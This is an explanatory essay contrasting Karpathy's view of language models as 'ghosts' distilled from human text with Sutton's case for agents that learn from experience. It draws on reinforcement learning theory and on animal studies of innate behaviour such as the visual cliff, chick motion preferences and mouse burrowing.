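# Language models as ghosts of human data, and the contrast with evolved animal minds

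## What does it mean to call a language model a ghost rather than an animal?

A language model is a neural network that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text continues. The assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They write software and solve hard mathematics problems, and they got most of that ability from human writing. This makes it difficult to say what sort of intelligence they have, or whether "intelligence" is the right word. The only other intelligence we can compare them with is that of animals, including humans.

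In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) that today's frontier research "is not about building animals. It is about summoning ghosts." By "ghost" he meant a system whose abilities come mainly from imitating human text, with later training added on top. He called such systems "imperfect replicas" and a "statistical distillation of humanity's documents". He thought "ghost" or "spirit" a fair word because the systems are wholly digital and mimic people, not because they are supernatural. An animal, in this debate, is a mind that evolution shaped and that keeps learning from its own actions throughout its life.

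Karpathy was answering Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward) and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton had set out his objections to language models in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Both men think language models are unlike animals, but they disagree about whether this makes the models unusable as a starting point.

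### How developers make a language model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network begins with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. It takes a stretch of text as input and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was one half, and about 6.6 bits if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce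 more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

A language model retains very little of any one document in its training data. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel calculated that Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, has about 0.07 bits of storage for each token. Karpathy, his guest, called the result a "hazy recollection" of the internet. He added that pretraining not only stores knowledge but also develops general procedures in the network, including in-context learning, the ability to adapt to information in the current input without changing the weights.

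Developers next fine-tune the network on examples. People write or select good responses to requests, and the network learns to imitate them token by token, as before, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces several answers, people mark the ones they prefer, and a second network learns to predict those preferences. Training then shifts the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), Karpathy described these three stages as the stable recipe at every laboratory at the start of 2025.

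During 2025 the laboratories added a fourth training stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems that software can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a test, and earns a reward for a correct result without being shown a solution. In a passage of his *2025 LLM Year in Review* quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy wrote that models trained this way begin to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches, which looks to people like reasoning. Elsewhere in the review, he wrote that this stage took computing power originally meant for pretraining, so the year's models stayed about the same size but had much longer reinforcement learning runs. When training ends, developers normally freeze the weights, so the public uses a fixed network.

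An animal gets its abilities from both evolution and learning. Over many generations, variation and selection alter a genome, which directs the growth of a brain. During its lifetime, the animal senses, acts, meets the consequences and changes as it goes, with no point at which training stops and use begins. Nobody supplies it with the correct action at any stage, whereas a language model in pretraining is given the correct action at every step. Sutton told Patel that supervised learning, meaning learning from examples of the right output, does not happen in nature, and Karpathy agrees. Animals watch others do things, but nobody moves their limbs for them while they learn. The nearest case Karpathy could think of was a parent holding a child's hand around a spoon, and he doubted that the child's brain trains on the motion even then.

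### How the argument unfolded

In June 2025, before he contrasted language models with animals, Karpathy called them "people spirits" at a Y Combinator event for students and founders in San Francisco. Shawn Wang's notes on the talk, *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025), record that he defined these as stochastic simulations of people, with a kind of emergent psychology. The notes also include two weaknesses that Karpathy described. The first is jaggedness, meaning that a model's abilities are uneven, so it can solve complex mathematics and then judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. For the second, he compared a model to a colleague with anterograde amnesia, who keeps a short-term memory but can no longer turn it into lasting knowledge.

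In an interview published on 26 September, Sutton told Patel that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation rather than what will happen in the world. Patel offered a view common in the industry, that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess at most problems, so it succeeds some of the time and can then learn from those successes by trial and error. Sutton replied that a first guess has to be about something, and that a system with no goal has no right answer to compare its guess with. When Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton allowed that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he distinguished mathematics from the physical world, where a learner has to discover the consequences. He would rather study what people share with other animals, and he thought that understanding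 a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Karpathy replied five days later, and much of his reply concerns the "bitter lesson", Sutton's claim in a 2019 essay that general methods which use more computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge. Karpathy observed that language model researchers treat the essay almost as scripture, yet Sutton himself doubted that their models fit the lesson. He then discussed two cases that people cite as proof that a machine could learn everything from experience alone. The program AlphaZero learned the board game Go without seeing any human games, but it did so in a simple, closed world that he compared to a harder version of tic-tac-toe. He doubted that animals were a good precedent because they do not start from nothing. A zebra, for example, can run within an hour or so of its birth. On his account, evolution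 gives animals their starting point, and pretraining, which he called "our crappy evolution", gives machines theirs.

On 17 October Karpathy discussed the same subject with Patel and was more explicit about his motives. He said he was trying to build useful things, not animals, and that nobody in the industry is running evolution. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge. Karpathy thought the objection was fair and answered with the point about general procedures.

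In a short follow-up post, *The space of minds*, Karpathy shifted the emphasis of the argument from imitation to selection. Lei Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* dates the post to 29 November. Karpathy wrote that animal minds occupy one small region in a large space of possible minds because the pressure to survive produced them. Language models face different pressures: to reproduce text, to collect rewards on tasks, and to please the average user. He listed the drives he would expect each kind of pressure to produce, and called language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence.

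Karpathy's latest restatement of the ghost view is also his most modest. He gave it at a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which *AI Ascent 2026* (Sequoia Capital, 2026) dates to 20 April. Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the firm, asked him what the ghost framing changes in practice. In the transcript, *Andrej Karpathy* (Sequoia Capital, 2026), he answers that he is not sure it has "real practical power" and that it is "a little bit of philosophizing". It mostly makes him wary of expecting that what works on animals will work on a model. He said, for example, that shouting at a model makes no difference, though he offered no measurement for that. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) is more definite, describing language models as "jagged, alien tools" without curiosity, play or biological drives. It is the firmest statement of the ghost view under his name, but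 he explains at the top that a language model wrote it from his posts and the recording.

### Origin, nature and future

The word "ghost" bundles together claims that need different evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject the next.

The claim about origin is that different optimisation processes produced language models and animals. This is hardly in dispute, and Sutton assumes it in his complaint. But the balance between pretraining and later training has shifted. In October 2025 Karpathy called everything after pretraining "some sprinkle on top"; in December he wrote that most of the year's progress in ability had come from the new reinforcement learning stage. The two remarks are compatible if, as he held in November, human text still supplies most of the information that shapes the weights. Even so, a model that gets a growing share of its skill from its own attempts fits his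 October definition of a ghost less neatly than a base model does.

The claim about nature, that a language model is a statistical replica of people, does not follow from its origin. A network could learn from text alone and still develop inner workings that resemble those of a brain, and Karpathy's own remarks support both views. He has described the model as a statistical imitator of any region of its training data. Yet he told Patel that pretraining builds small problem-solving circuits, that he would like to strip away the memorised knowledge and keep this "cognitive core", and that the transformer, the network design behind these models, reminds him of a piece of cortical tissue. If the model has a core worth extracting, calling it a replica leaves out an important part of it. The word is also imprecise about what is copied. Karpathy sometimes says that models copy humans and sometimes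 that they copy humanity's documents, which record only a fraction of what people do and rarely cover skills such as keeping one's balance.

Karpathy left two possibilities open. Further training might make ghosts more like animals, in which case the two would have differed only in their starting points. Or they might drift further apart and stay apart, as planes differ from birds. That would not make ghosts failed animals, just as planes are not failed birds. He told Patel that he favours making models somewhat more animal-like. But he gave no odds or dates for either outcome, so almost any development would be consistent with what he wrote.

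### How far Karpathy and Sutton really disagree

Karpathy concedes that people have had a hand in every stage of a frontier model's training: they wrote the pretraining text, they curated the fine-tuning examples, and engineers tune the mix of reinforcement learning tasks. He also accepts that nobody has a single clean algorithm that could learn from experience in the world alone, that finding one would be a huge breakthrough, and that there is "a very good chance" of better approaches than the present one. He suspects that his colleagues spend too much effort on getting more out of the current method and too little on looking for others.

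In *Animals vs Ghosts*, he attaches "double digit percent uncertainty" to his opinions that animal intelligence still holds ideas worth borrowing, and that the bitter lesson is correct but works better as an ideal to pursue than as something engineers can fully reach. In the next paragraph, he says without that hedge that researchers are summoning ghosts.

| Question | Karpathy | Sutton |
|---|---|---|
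| Are language models like animals? | No; a different process made them | No; they mimic people |
| Do animals learn from examples of the correct action? | No | No |
| Do language models fit the bitter lesson? | In practice, perhaps; in the pure sense, no | In part; he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them |
| What do animals show? | How much evolution builds in before learning starts | How much a creature can learn without being taught |
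| How much human thinking rests on trial and error? | Little; it serves mainly for motor skills | It is the foundation, and language is a thin layer on top |
| Is human text a usable starting point? | Yes, the best one to hand | No; such starts have lost out in practice |

On the last row, neither man argues that the other's route is impossible. Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad. But he argues from history that each time researchers have started there, they became attached to the human knowledge, and methods that scaled better overtook their work. He called the psychological part of this explanation speculation. Karpathy also argues from history, including a failure of his own. In OpenAI's early years he worked on Universe, a project in which agents were to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys and clicked more or less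 at random, and rewards came too rarely for them to learn anything. He now thinks the attempt was years too early. Today's developers are again building agents that use a computer, but on top of language models.

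## What is the case for machines that learn from their own experience?

Sutton follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. His case for machines that learn by trial and error starts from this definition. Such machines would have to overcome the shortage of rewards that made Universe fail, and Sutton has a partial answer to how they could.

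His objection is based on this definition. He argues that a system with no goal has no right answer to check a first guess against, so nothing counts as prior knowledge. He concludes that imitating human text, which does not supply a goal, cannot be a foundation for later learning.

### Does the argument hold?

Patel disputed the claim about goals, saying that language models do have one, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that predicting tokens does not influence them, and that a system that only predicts accurately is not trying to bring anything about. This is true of pretraining, where the text is fixed whatever the network predicts, but not of later reinforcement learning, where the model's own output determines whether it earns a reward. Sutton's objection therefore applies much more to base models than to the assistants people use.

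The two men also disagreed about whether a language model makes predictions that could turn out right or wrong. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next. Sutton accepted that the model would answer, but he denied that the answer was a substantive prediction, because the model does not change when something else happens. His standard is demanding because it requires lasting learning, whereas a printed weather forecast is still a forecast even though it does not change when the rain fails to come.

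The weakest step in Sutton's argument is the one about prior knowledge. A road map has no destination, but it is useful prior knowledge for anyone who later wants to go somewhere. Sutton's own theory allows for this, since he told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world from the consequences of its actions, not from reward. Much of what an agent knows is therefore true or false whatever its goal. Sutton can still object that human text does not record the consequences of the learner's own actions. That objection is about the source of the knowledge, and how serious it is depends on how well models trained on text perform once they begin to act.

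Sutton has since put his position more mildly. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it should work together with learning. Khurram Javed, his former student and now his business partner, adds that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, but he objects that the model stops learning when people start to use it. This is much closer to Patel's view than the 2025 interview suggested, though Javed doubts that anyone could simply switch on continual learning in an existing language model. The algorithms he has in mind learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so he thinks developers would have to train a new model from the beginning.

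### The four parts of an agent

Sutton describes an agent's life as one long stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and intelligence as changing the actions to get more reward. Everything the agent knows is a claim about this stream, so it can keep checking its knowledge against what happens next and correcting it.

The agent that Sutton described to Patel has four parts, which can be illustrated with a squirrel trying to get into a bird feeder. Perception turns what the squirrel sees and feels into a sense of its present situation, such as being halfway up the pole with a metal guard above it. The policy selects an action for that situation. The value function produces a single number for how well things are going, and the transition model predicts what each possible action would lead to, including a fall. Transition models can also be abstract. Sutton's example was Patel's knowledge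 of how to travel from California to Edmonton for the interview.

The reward can be anything. In chess it is winning, for a squirrel it may be nuts, and for animals in general Sutton would say it is gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better. Patel wondered whether a signal with so little information could teach an agent everything a new employee learns on the job. Sutton answered that most of the learning would come from sensation, through the transition model, and that the reward is a small but crucial part of it.

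### Learning from a change in expectations

Some rewards arrive years after the actions that earned them. Sutton's answer to this problem is temporal-difference learning, a method he published in 1988, in which an agent learns from changes in its own expectations without waiting for the final result. The central quantity is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent was in, and s′ is the one it has just reached. V(s) and V(s′) are its estimates of the reward still to come from each. The reward received on the way is r. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent then corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction of the error, which is the step size α:

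V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 0.5, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 0.7. The game is not over, so r = 0. With γ = 1, the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52. The positive error also adjusts the policy to make the same capture more likely in that position. If the later estimate stayed at 0.7, the earlier estimate would reach about 0.63 after ten updates.

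The program's estimates have to be tied to actual results, which come at the end of each game. On the last move there is no later position to estimate, so the error is the actual result minus the result the program expected. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads back from the final moves to the opening. Sutton told Patel that TD-Gammon, a backgammon program Gerry Tesauro trained this way, beat the best players in the world.

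Patel asked how this could work for someone founding a company, who may wait ten years for a payoff. Sutton said the principle is the same. When the founder makes progress, the estimated chance of success goes up, and the increase rewards the steps that led to it. If the agent updates its estimates once a day, a payoff ten years away keeps almost none of its value with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but about 69 per cent with γ = 0.9999.

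A founder, however, gets far fewer attempts than a backgammon program, which can play thousands of games. Few people finish even two ten-year ventures, so founders' belief that a first paying customer is good news cannot come mainly from the results of their own earlier ventures. It could come from planning with a good transition model, which is probably what Sutton would say. It could also come from what other people have said and written about business, in which case trial and error starts with estimates from human knowledge.

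Temporal-difference learning does not answer Karpathy's worry, partly because an agent has to find some reward before the formula can spread information about it. If every estimate starts at zero and no reward ever arrives, every error is zero too, and the agent learns nothing about what to do. Universe came close to this. An animal avoids the problem because evolution has already made some things pleasant and others painful, which is the kind of head start Karpathy wants from pretraining. Karpathy also thinks trial and error serves mainly for motor skills, so for him even a complete account of it would leave most of human intelligence unexplained.

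Sutton acknowledges that problems remain. He told Patel that no current method is good at carrying over what an agent learns in one situation to others, and that when networks do generalise well, it is because researchers have adjusted them until they did. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that the field has no example of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. That claim is too strong, because MuZero, a DeepMind program, learned a model of each game it played and used it to plan. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim in the interview to systems that also discover their own abstractions.

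### The "era of experience"

In April 2025, five months before the Patel interview, Sutton and David Silver, who created AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, described what agents that learn from their own experience might do outside games. Their paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), divides recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, agents mastered games and other closed tasks with clear rewards but could not handle the open-ended problems of the real world. In the era of human data, language models became far more general, but researchers largely gave up on agents that discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next era to combine this generality with the ability to discover new knowledge. They argue that human text good enough to improve a strong model is running out and cannot contain discoveries people have not made yet.

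They expect agents of the new era to differ from chatbots in four ways. One is that an agent would have a continuous stream of experience, whereas a chatbot typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. They imagine a health assistant that would follow a user's sleep and activity for months, adapt its advice, and give up short-term benefits for a long-term goal.

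The actions and observations of an agent that learns from experience would also be grounded in its environment. Most language models receive text from a person and send text back, whereas an animal communicates with the same muscles and senses that it uses for everything else. Silver and Sutton want agents to run code, operate computers, read environmental sensors and control laboratory equipment. They saw the start of this in the agents of early 2025 that used a computer through the same screen as a person.

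Grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions, are the part of the proposal that departs furthest from how developers trained chatbots at the time. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is judging the agent's action before anyone has seen the result. If somebody bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, the reward is grounded even though it comes from a person, because it depends on what happened. Silver and Sutton argue that the first kind of rating prevents an agent from discovering good strategies that its raters underrate. Exam results, energy consumption and the strength of a new material could also serve as grounded rewards.

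The last difference is in how agents reason. Language models learned to write out their reasoning partly by imitating people, and Silver and Sutton think it highly unlikely that human language is the most efficient way to think. They also worry that agents will inherit human mistakes. An agent trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem with spirits, and people moved past such ideas by testing them against the world. An agent with a world model could do the same, for example by predicting how recommending a gym would change a user's heart rate and then checking the result. This is a good argument for experiments, but not for doing without human knowledge. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed himself says that a person who makes a scientific breakthrough first accumulates what others know and then builds new abstractions from experience.

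An agent that pursued one fixed measurement would be of little use to people who want different things, so Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level process in which the agent learns to increase a reward and user feedback adjusts that reward to better satisfy the user. A neural network computes the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with its user and environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user then reports being exhausted, training adjusts the network, perhaps to give more weight to sleep, and the agent pursues the revised reward. A small amount of human feedback could therefore direct a large amount of learning that needs no human involvement.

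Silver and Sutton do not say how much feedback the reward network would need, how often it should change, or what should happen when the user's opinion and the measurements disagree. They also do not explain how the network would initially relate "improve my fitness" to heart rate. At present, the obvious way to supply that link is a model trained on human text. They report no experiment with an agent of the kind they describe. Their main example of the transition, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs before generating a hundred million of its own.

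The paper's view of existing systems is also more favorable than Sutton's has been since. A footnote counts adaptation within a model's context as a form of reinforcement learning, whereas Sutton now complains that the weights of language models never change. The paper also describes today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, as a powerful enough foundation. Fifteen months later, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of a thorough reworking, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

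### Do language models follow the bitter lesson?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that building human understanding into a program helps in the short term and satisfies researchers, but progress then levels off and a method based on search or learning overtakes it. Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper while researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount.

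One of his examples is the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Another is a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, where some entrants who used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

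Both sides can find support in the essay for their view of language models. Nobody writes rules of grammar into a language model, and the models have improved as developers used more computation. Sutton counted deep learning's later success in speech recognition as a further step in the same direction, even though those systems trained on huge sets of examples, typically recordings that people had transcribed. On this reading, the "human knowledge" that holds a system back means rules that researchers design, which language models avoid. But Sutton ends the essay by calling for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and a network trained to reproduce human documents contains a great deal of that.

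In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but the finite supply of human text will later hold them back. His claim about human text is a forecast, and it will come true only if systems that learn from experience overtake language models on the same broad range of tasks. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one period of 70 years and need not apply to the next 70. The lesson gives some reason to expect that these systems will overtake language models, but the record of chess and speech programs cannot establish that they will.

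Laboratories have responded to the shortage of text by generating artificial training data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake". Javed argues that people still have to decide which artificial data is good, so the method cannot grow faster than human expertise. His example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Someone would have to understand the problem before producing useful data for it, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia Capital interviewers, replied that several self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed pointed to the large teams of engineers who build each simulation and repair it whenever it fails to match real roads. He proposes that the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His reply shows that simulation built by engineers is expensive and depends on people,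 but not that it fails.

### The big world hypothesis

The objection to artificial data is based on an idea that Javed and Sutton call the big world hypothesis. According to a summary of a seminar by Javed, published by Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, so the agent cannot represent the best possible policy or value function. It has to use approximations, which Sutton expects to be severe. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot each hold a complete model of the other.

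A small example shows why this would favour learning that never stops. A learner that can store only one number must predict the daily temperature. It spends some months where the temperature is always 0 degrees, then some months where it is always 20. The best fixed prediction is 10, which is wrong by 10 degrees every day. A learner that keeps adjusting is badly wrong for a few days after each move and nearly right the rest of the time. A learner that could store two numbers would not have this problem, but the hypothesis is that the real world always contains more than any learner can store.

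When Patel asked how an agent could learn a job, Sutton said that a new employee becomes useful by encountering a particular part of the world, with its own clients and habits, that nobody could have taught them about in advance. This is a strong argument for learning during use but a weaker one against pretraining, since an agent that must keep learning can still benefit from starting with some knowledge.

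The hypothesis also doesn't settle where the new learning should be stored. A language model can adapt to a particular client through notes in its context while its weights stay the same. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, but he thinks an agent must also be able to revise what it has relied on for years. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he cites people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

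### From argument to laboratory

In June 2026, Sutton made a narrower criticism of generative AI, which allows language models a larger role than his earlier statements did. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he describes discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. Ordinary generative models produce variations but do not test them, so a good new idea is lost as easily as a bad one. A checkmate, a formally valid proof or a program that runs correctly can provide the missing evaluation. Sutton said that some systems with such a check can already make true discoveries, including Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model.

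This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model is the wrong place to start. If a language model can make real discoveries once it has a way to test its work, then what it learned by imitation is worth building on. The remaining disagreement is about how many kinds of work can be tested this way. Programs and proofs are easy to check, but software can test few other kinds of work.

The following month, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. The lab is named after a design that Sutton presented at NeurIPS 2025. The abstract, *The Oak Architecture*, describes an agent that learns continually in every component, learns a separate step size for each weight, and keeps creating new abstractions. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the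 long-term goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts of power, about as much as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, because storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

Silver has also left DeepMind, to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), the company's first funding round was reportedly about one billion dollars. Investors are evidently willing to fund an attempt, but neither company's funding shows that the approach works.

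Sutton's own forecast leaves a substantial chance of failure. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, an audience member asked him when the era of experience would have its ChatGPT moment. He said that nobody could answer this precisely, but on the related question of when people will understand intelligence at a deep level, he gave his standard estimate of a 10 per cent chance by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040 (金, 2026, *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*).

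## What can newborn animals do before they have had time to learn it?

Karpathy responds to Sutton with the example of a newborn zebra, which can run "within a few dozen minutes" of birth. He argues that it cannot have learned to run from scratch, since a foal that twitched its muscles at random, like an untrained reinforcement learning program, would not get far. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation, meaning abilities developing through growth, and that the rest mostly adjusts something powerful that already existed.

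Karpathy gave no source for the zebra example, and the time he gave was a few dozen minutes at first but a few minutes when he repeated the example to Patel. Nobody disputes that hoofed animals walk soon after birth, but it is harder to show that they haven't learned to. A foal can kick during its roughly one year in the womb, and half an hour after birth is long enough for some learning. Even if running is inherited, reasoning might not be, so the zebra example alone cannot show that animals don't acquire their intelligence from scratch.

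Researchers test whether an animal has to learn an ability by taking away the opportunity to learn it. They raise the animal in the dark, with foster parents of another species, or without the ability to move, and then see what it can do. If the ability appears anyway, they call it innate, meaning that the animal did not learn it from relevant experience. An innate ability may still need light, exercise or time to develop.

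### The visual cliff

In the late 1950s, the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk built a "visual cliff" at Cornell University. As Spelke describes in *Eleanor Jack Gibson* (2023), a narrow raised platform ran above the middle of a horizontal sheet of glass. On one side, patterned paper lay directly beneath the glass, so the surface looked like a small step down. On the other, the same paper lay on the floor far below. The glass could support an animal on both sides, so only the appearance of the deep side could deter it.

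*The Visual Cliff's Forgotten Menagerie* (Rodkey, 2015) points out that the first subjects of the visual cliff experiment were rats, though textbooks usually present it as an experiment on babies. Gibson and Walk had raised some of the rats in complete darkness. When these rats first came into the light, they stepped down on the shallow side and avoided the deep one, as rats raised in the light did. They had never seen anything before, so they cannot have learned which sights go with a fall. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* reports that no chicks, lambs or kids less than a day old crossed to the deep side. Scientific American's *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960) states in its summary that all species tested so far seemed able to avoid a drop as soon as they could move about.

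Kittens raised in the dark, however, wandered over both sides on their first day in the light. Gibson and Walk then gave them several days of visual experience. Spelke explains in *Gibson's Work 'An Extended Reply to Helmholtz'* (2017) that the kittens got this experience on the glass itself. Everything that happened to them there showed that the deep side was safe, but they still came to avoid it as much as normally raised kittens do.

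This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that animals learn the danger of heights by trial and error. The kittens came to no harm when they crossed the deep side, so a learner that began with no preference and updated its estimates from the results should have stayed indifferent. The kittens needed time in the light, but they didn't need to learn from falling. The result is easier to fit with Sutton's wider theory, in which anything can be the reward. If evolution has made the sight of a drop unpleasant, that displeasure is itself a reward signal, and the kittens could have learned from it once their vision worked, but they would still have inherited the dislike of drops.

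### What a newly hatched chick approaches

Young chicks imprint: they form a strong attachment to an object they see early in life, normally their mother. If a chick could imprint on anything, it could become attached to a swaying branch because it saw that first. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) asked whether chicks are drawn to the movement of animals before they have seen any animal move.

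Researchers incubated and hatched 765 chicks in total darkness. Two hours after hatching, each chick spent half an hour on a slow treadmill, still in the dark, and then six minutes in a runway 80 centimetres long with a computer screen at each end. Both screens showed 13 moving points of light. For example, the points on one screen might follow the joints of a walking hen, while those on the other moved at random or turned together like a rigid object. The points had no feathers, colour or outline, so the chicks could respond only to motion. Each chick took the test once, which ruled out learning from an earlier trial.

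The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the random or the rigid display. But they did not prefer the hen to a walking cat, which might eat them, or to a "scrambled" hen, in which the researchers had shifted the starting position of every point so that the points no longer formed a coherent body. The chicks seem to inherit an attraction to semi-rigid motion, in which some points keep a fixed distance from each other while others do not, as in the limbs of any vertebrate.

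Vallortigara and colleagues think that a built-in system directs the chick toward the right class of object, and a learning system then picks up the details of the particular object it finds. Since the nearest moving vertebrate is usually the mother, a crude preference is enough. This shows how little evolution may need to specify when the environment reliably supplies the rest. The treadmill matters because earlier work had shown that such preferences develop only if the chick has been active, so even this ability depends on general experience.

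Human newborns show a similar preference. *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reviews studies in which two-day-old babies looked longer at the point-light hen than at a rigid moving object, but did not distinguish a coherent walker from a scrambled one. The babies had already had two days of visual experience, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from chicks.

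### Burrows that no mouse taught

Unlike stepping back from an edge, which is a single choice, digging a burrow takes a mouse hours and leaves a structure that researchers can measure. The oldfield mouse, *Peromyscus polionotus*, lives in the southeastern United States and digs a long entrance tunnel to a nest, then a second tunnel that rises from the nest and stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse escapes by breaking through the end of the second tunnel. Its close relative the deer mouse, *Peromyscus maniculatus*, digs one short tunnel and no escape route.

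Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, first measured burrows dug by wild oldfield mice at eight sites. The burrows averaged 181 centimetres in total length, with no significant difference between sites, although the mice dug less deeply in silty soil. The researchers then tested mice of two species that had grown up in captivity without ever touching sand. Each mouse spent 46 hours in an enclosure with 700 kilograms of hard-packed sand, and the researchers made a polyurethane cast of its burrow. Both species dug the burrow typical of their kind, and only the oldfield mice added escape tunnels.

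Weber and colleagues mated a female deer mouse with a male oldfield mouse. All 13 hybrid offspring dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as their father's. Their mother was a deer mouse, so conditions in the womb are unlikely to explain this. The researchers then bred the hybrids back to deer mice and tested 272 of the young, each of which had a one in two chance of inheriting any given gene variant from its oldfield grandfather. About 46 per cent dug an escape tunnel, close to the half expected if a single stretch of DNA were responsible. Only 36 dug entrance tunnels of full oldfield length. That is about one in eight, the chance of inheriting three separate variants together (½ × ½ × ½). The researchers searched the genome and found three regions linked to tunnel length and one linked to the escape tunnel.

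These regions explain less than one might expect from the neat ratios. The three for length together account for about 15 per cent of the variation among the backcrossed mice, and the one for the escape tunnel accounts for about 6 per cent. Because both species dig, the cross explains a difference in how they dig but not how a mouse comes to dig at all.

Parents could still have passed the behaviour on after birth, so Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, swapped pups between the species. Oldfield pups raised by deer mice dug escape tunnels as often as those that stayed with their own kind: 8 of 16, against 22 of 53. Deer mouse pups raised by oldfield mice never dug one. One of five oldfield mice dug a complete burrow at 17 days, a week before weaning, whereas no deer mouse did so until day 27. The early burrows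 were miniatures of the adult form and got longer as the mice grew. Oldfield mice were smaller than deer mice of the same age and ran less on a wheel, so greater strength or activity does not explain their earlier digging.

### Growing up without moving

When an animal has had no chance to practise a skill, maturation is the most likely explanation for it. In 1926 the American psychologist Leonard Carmichael let salamander and frog embryos develop in water containing an anaesthetic, which kept them motionless while untreated embryos began to twitch and then to swim. Once the untreated animals were swimming well, he moved the anaesthetised ones to fresh water. Within about half an hour they were swimming so well that he could hardly tell them apart from the others. The following year he anaesthetised animals that could already swim, and they took about as long to start again. The delay in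 the first experiment was therefore probably the drug wearing off rather than quick learning.

In 1939 the German researcher J. Grohmann kept young pigeons in narrow tubes where they could not move their wings, while others of the same age flapped freely in the nest. When the free birds could fly, he released the confined ones, and they flew about as well. Young pigeons apparently do not need to practice flapping to become able to fly.

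The conclusion holds for the basic skill but not for its finer points. Later researchers immobilised amphibian embryos and measured their movements in detail. Clawed frogs looked normal within hours, but when stimulated they swam less than usual for another one or two days. Salamanders had temporary defects in their muscles and skeletons, which suggests that movement before hatching helps to build the body even when the nervous system can develop without it.

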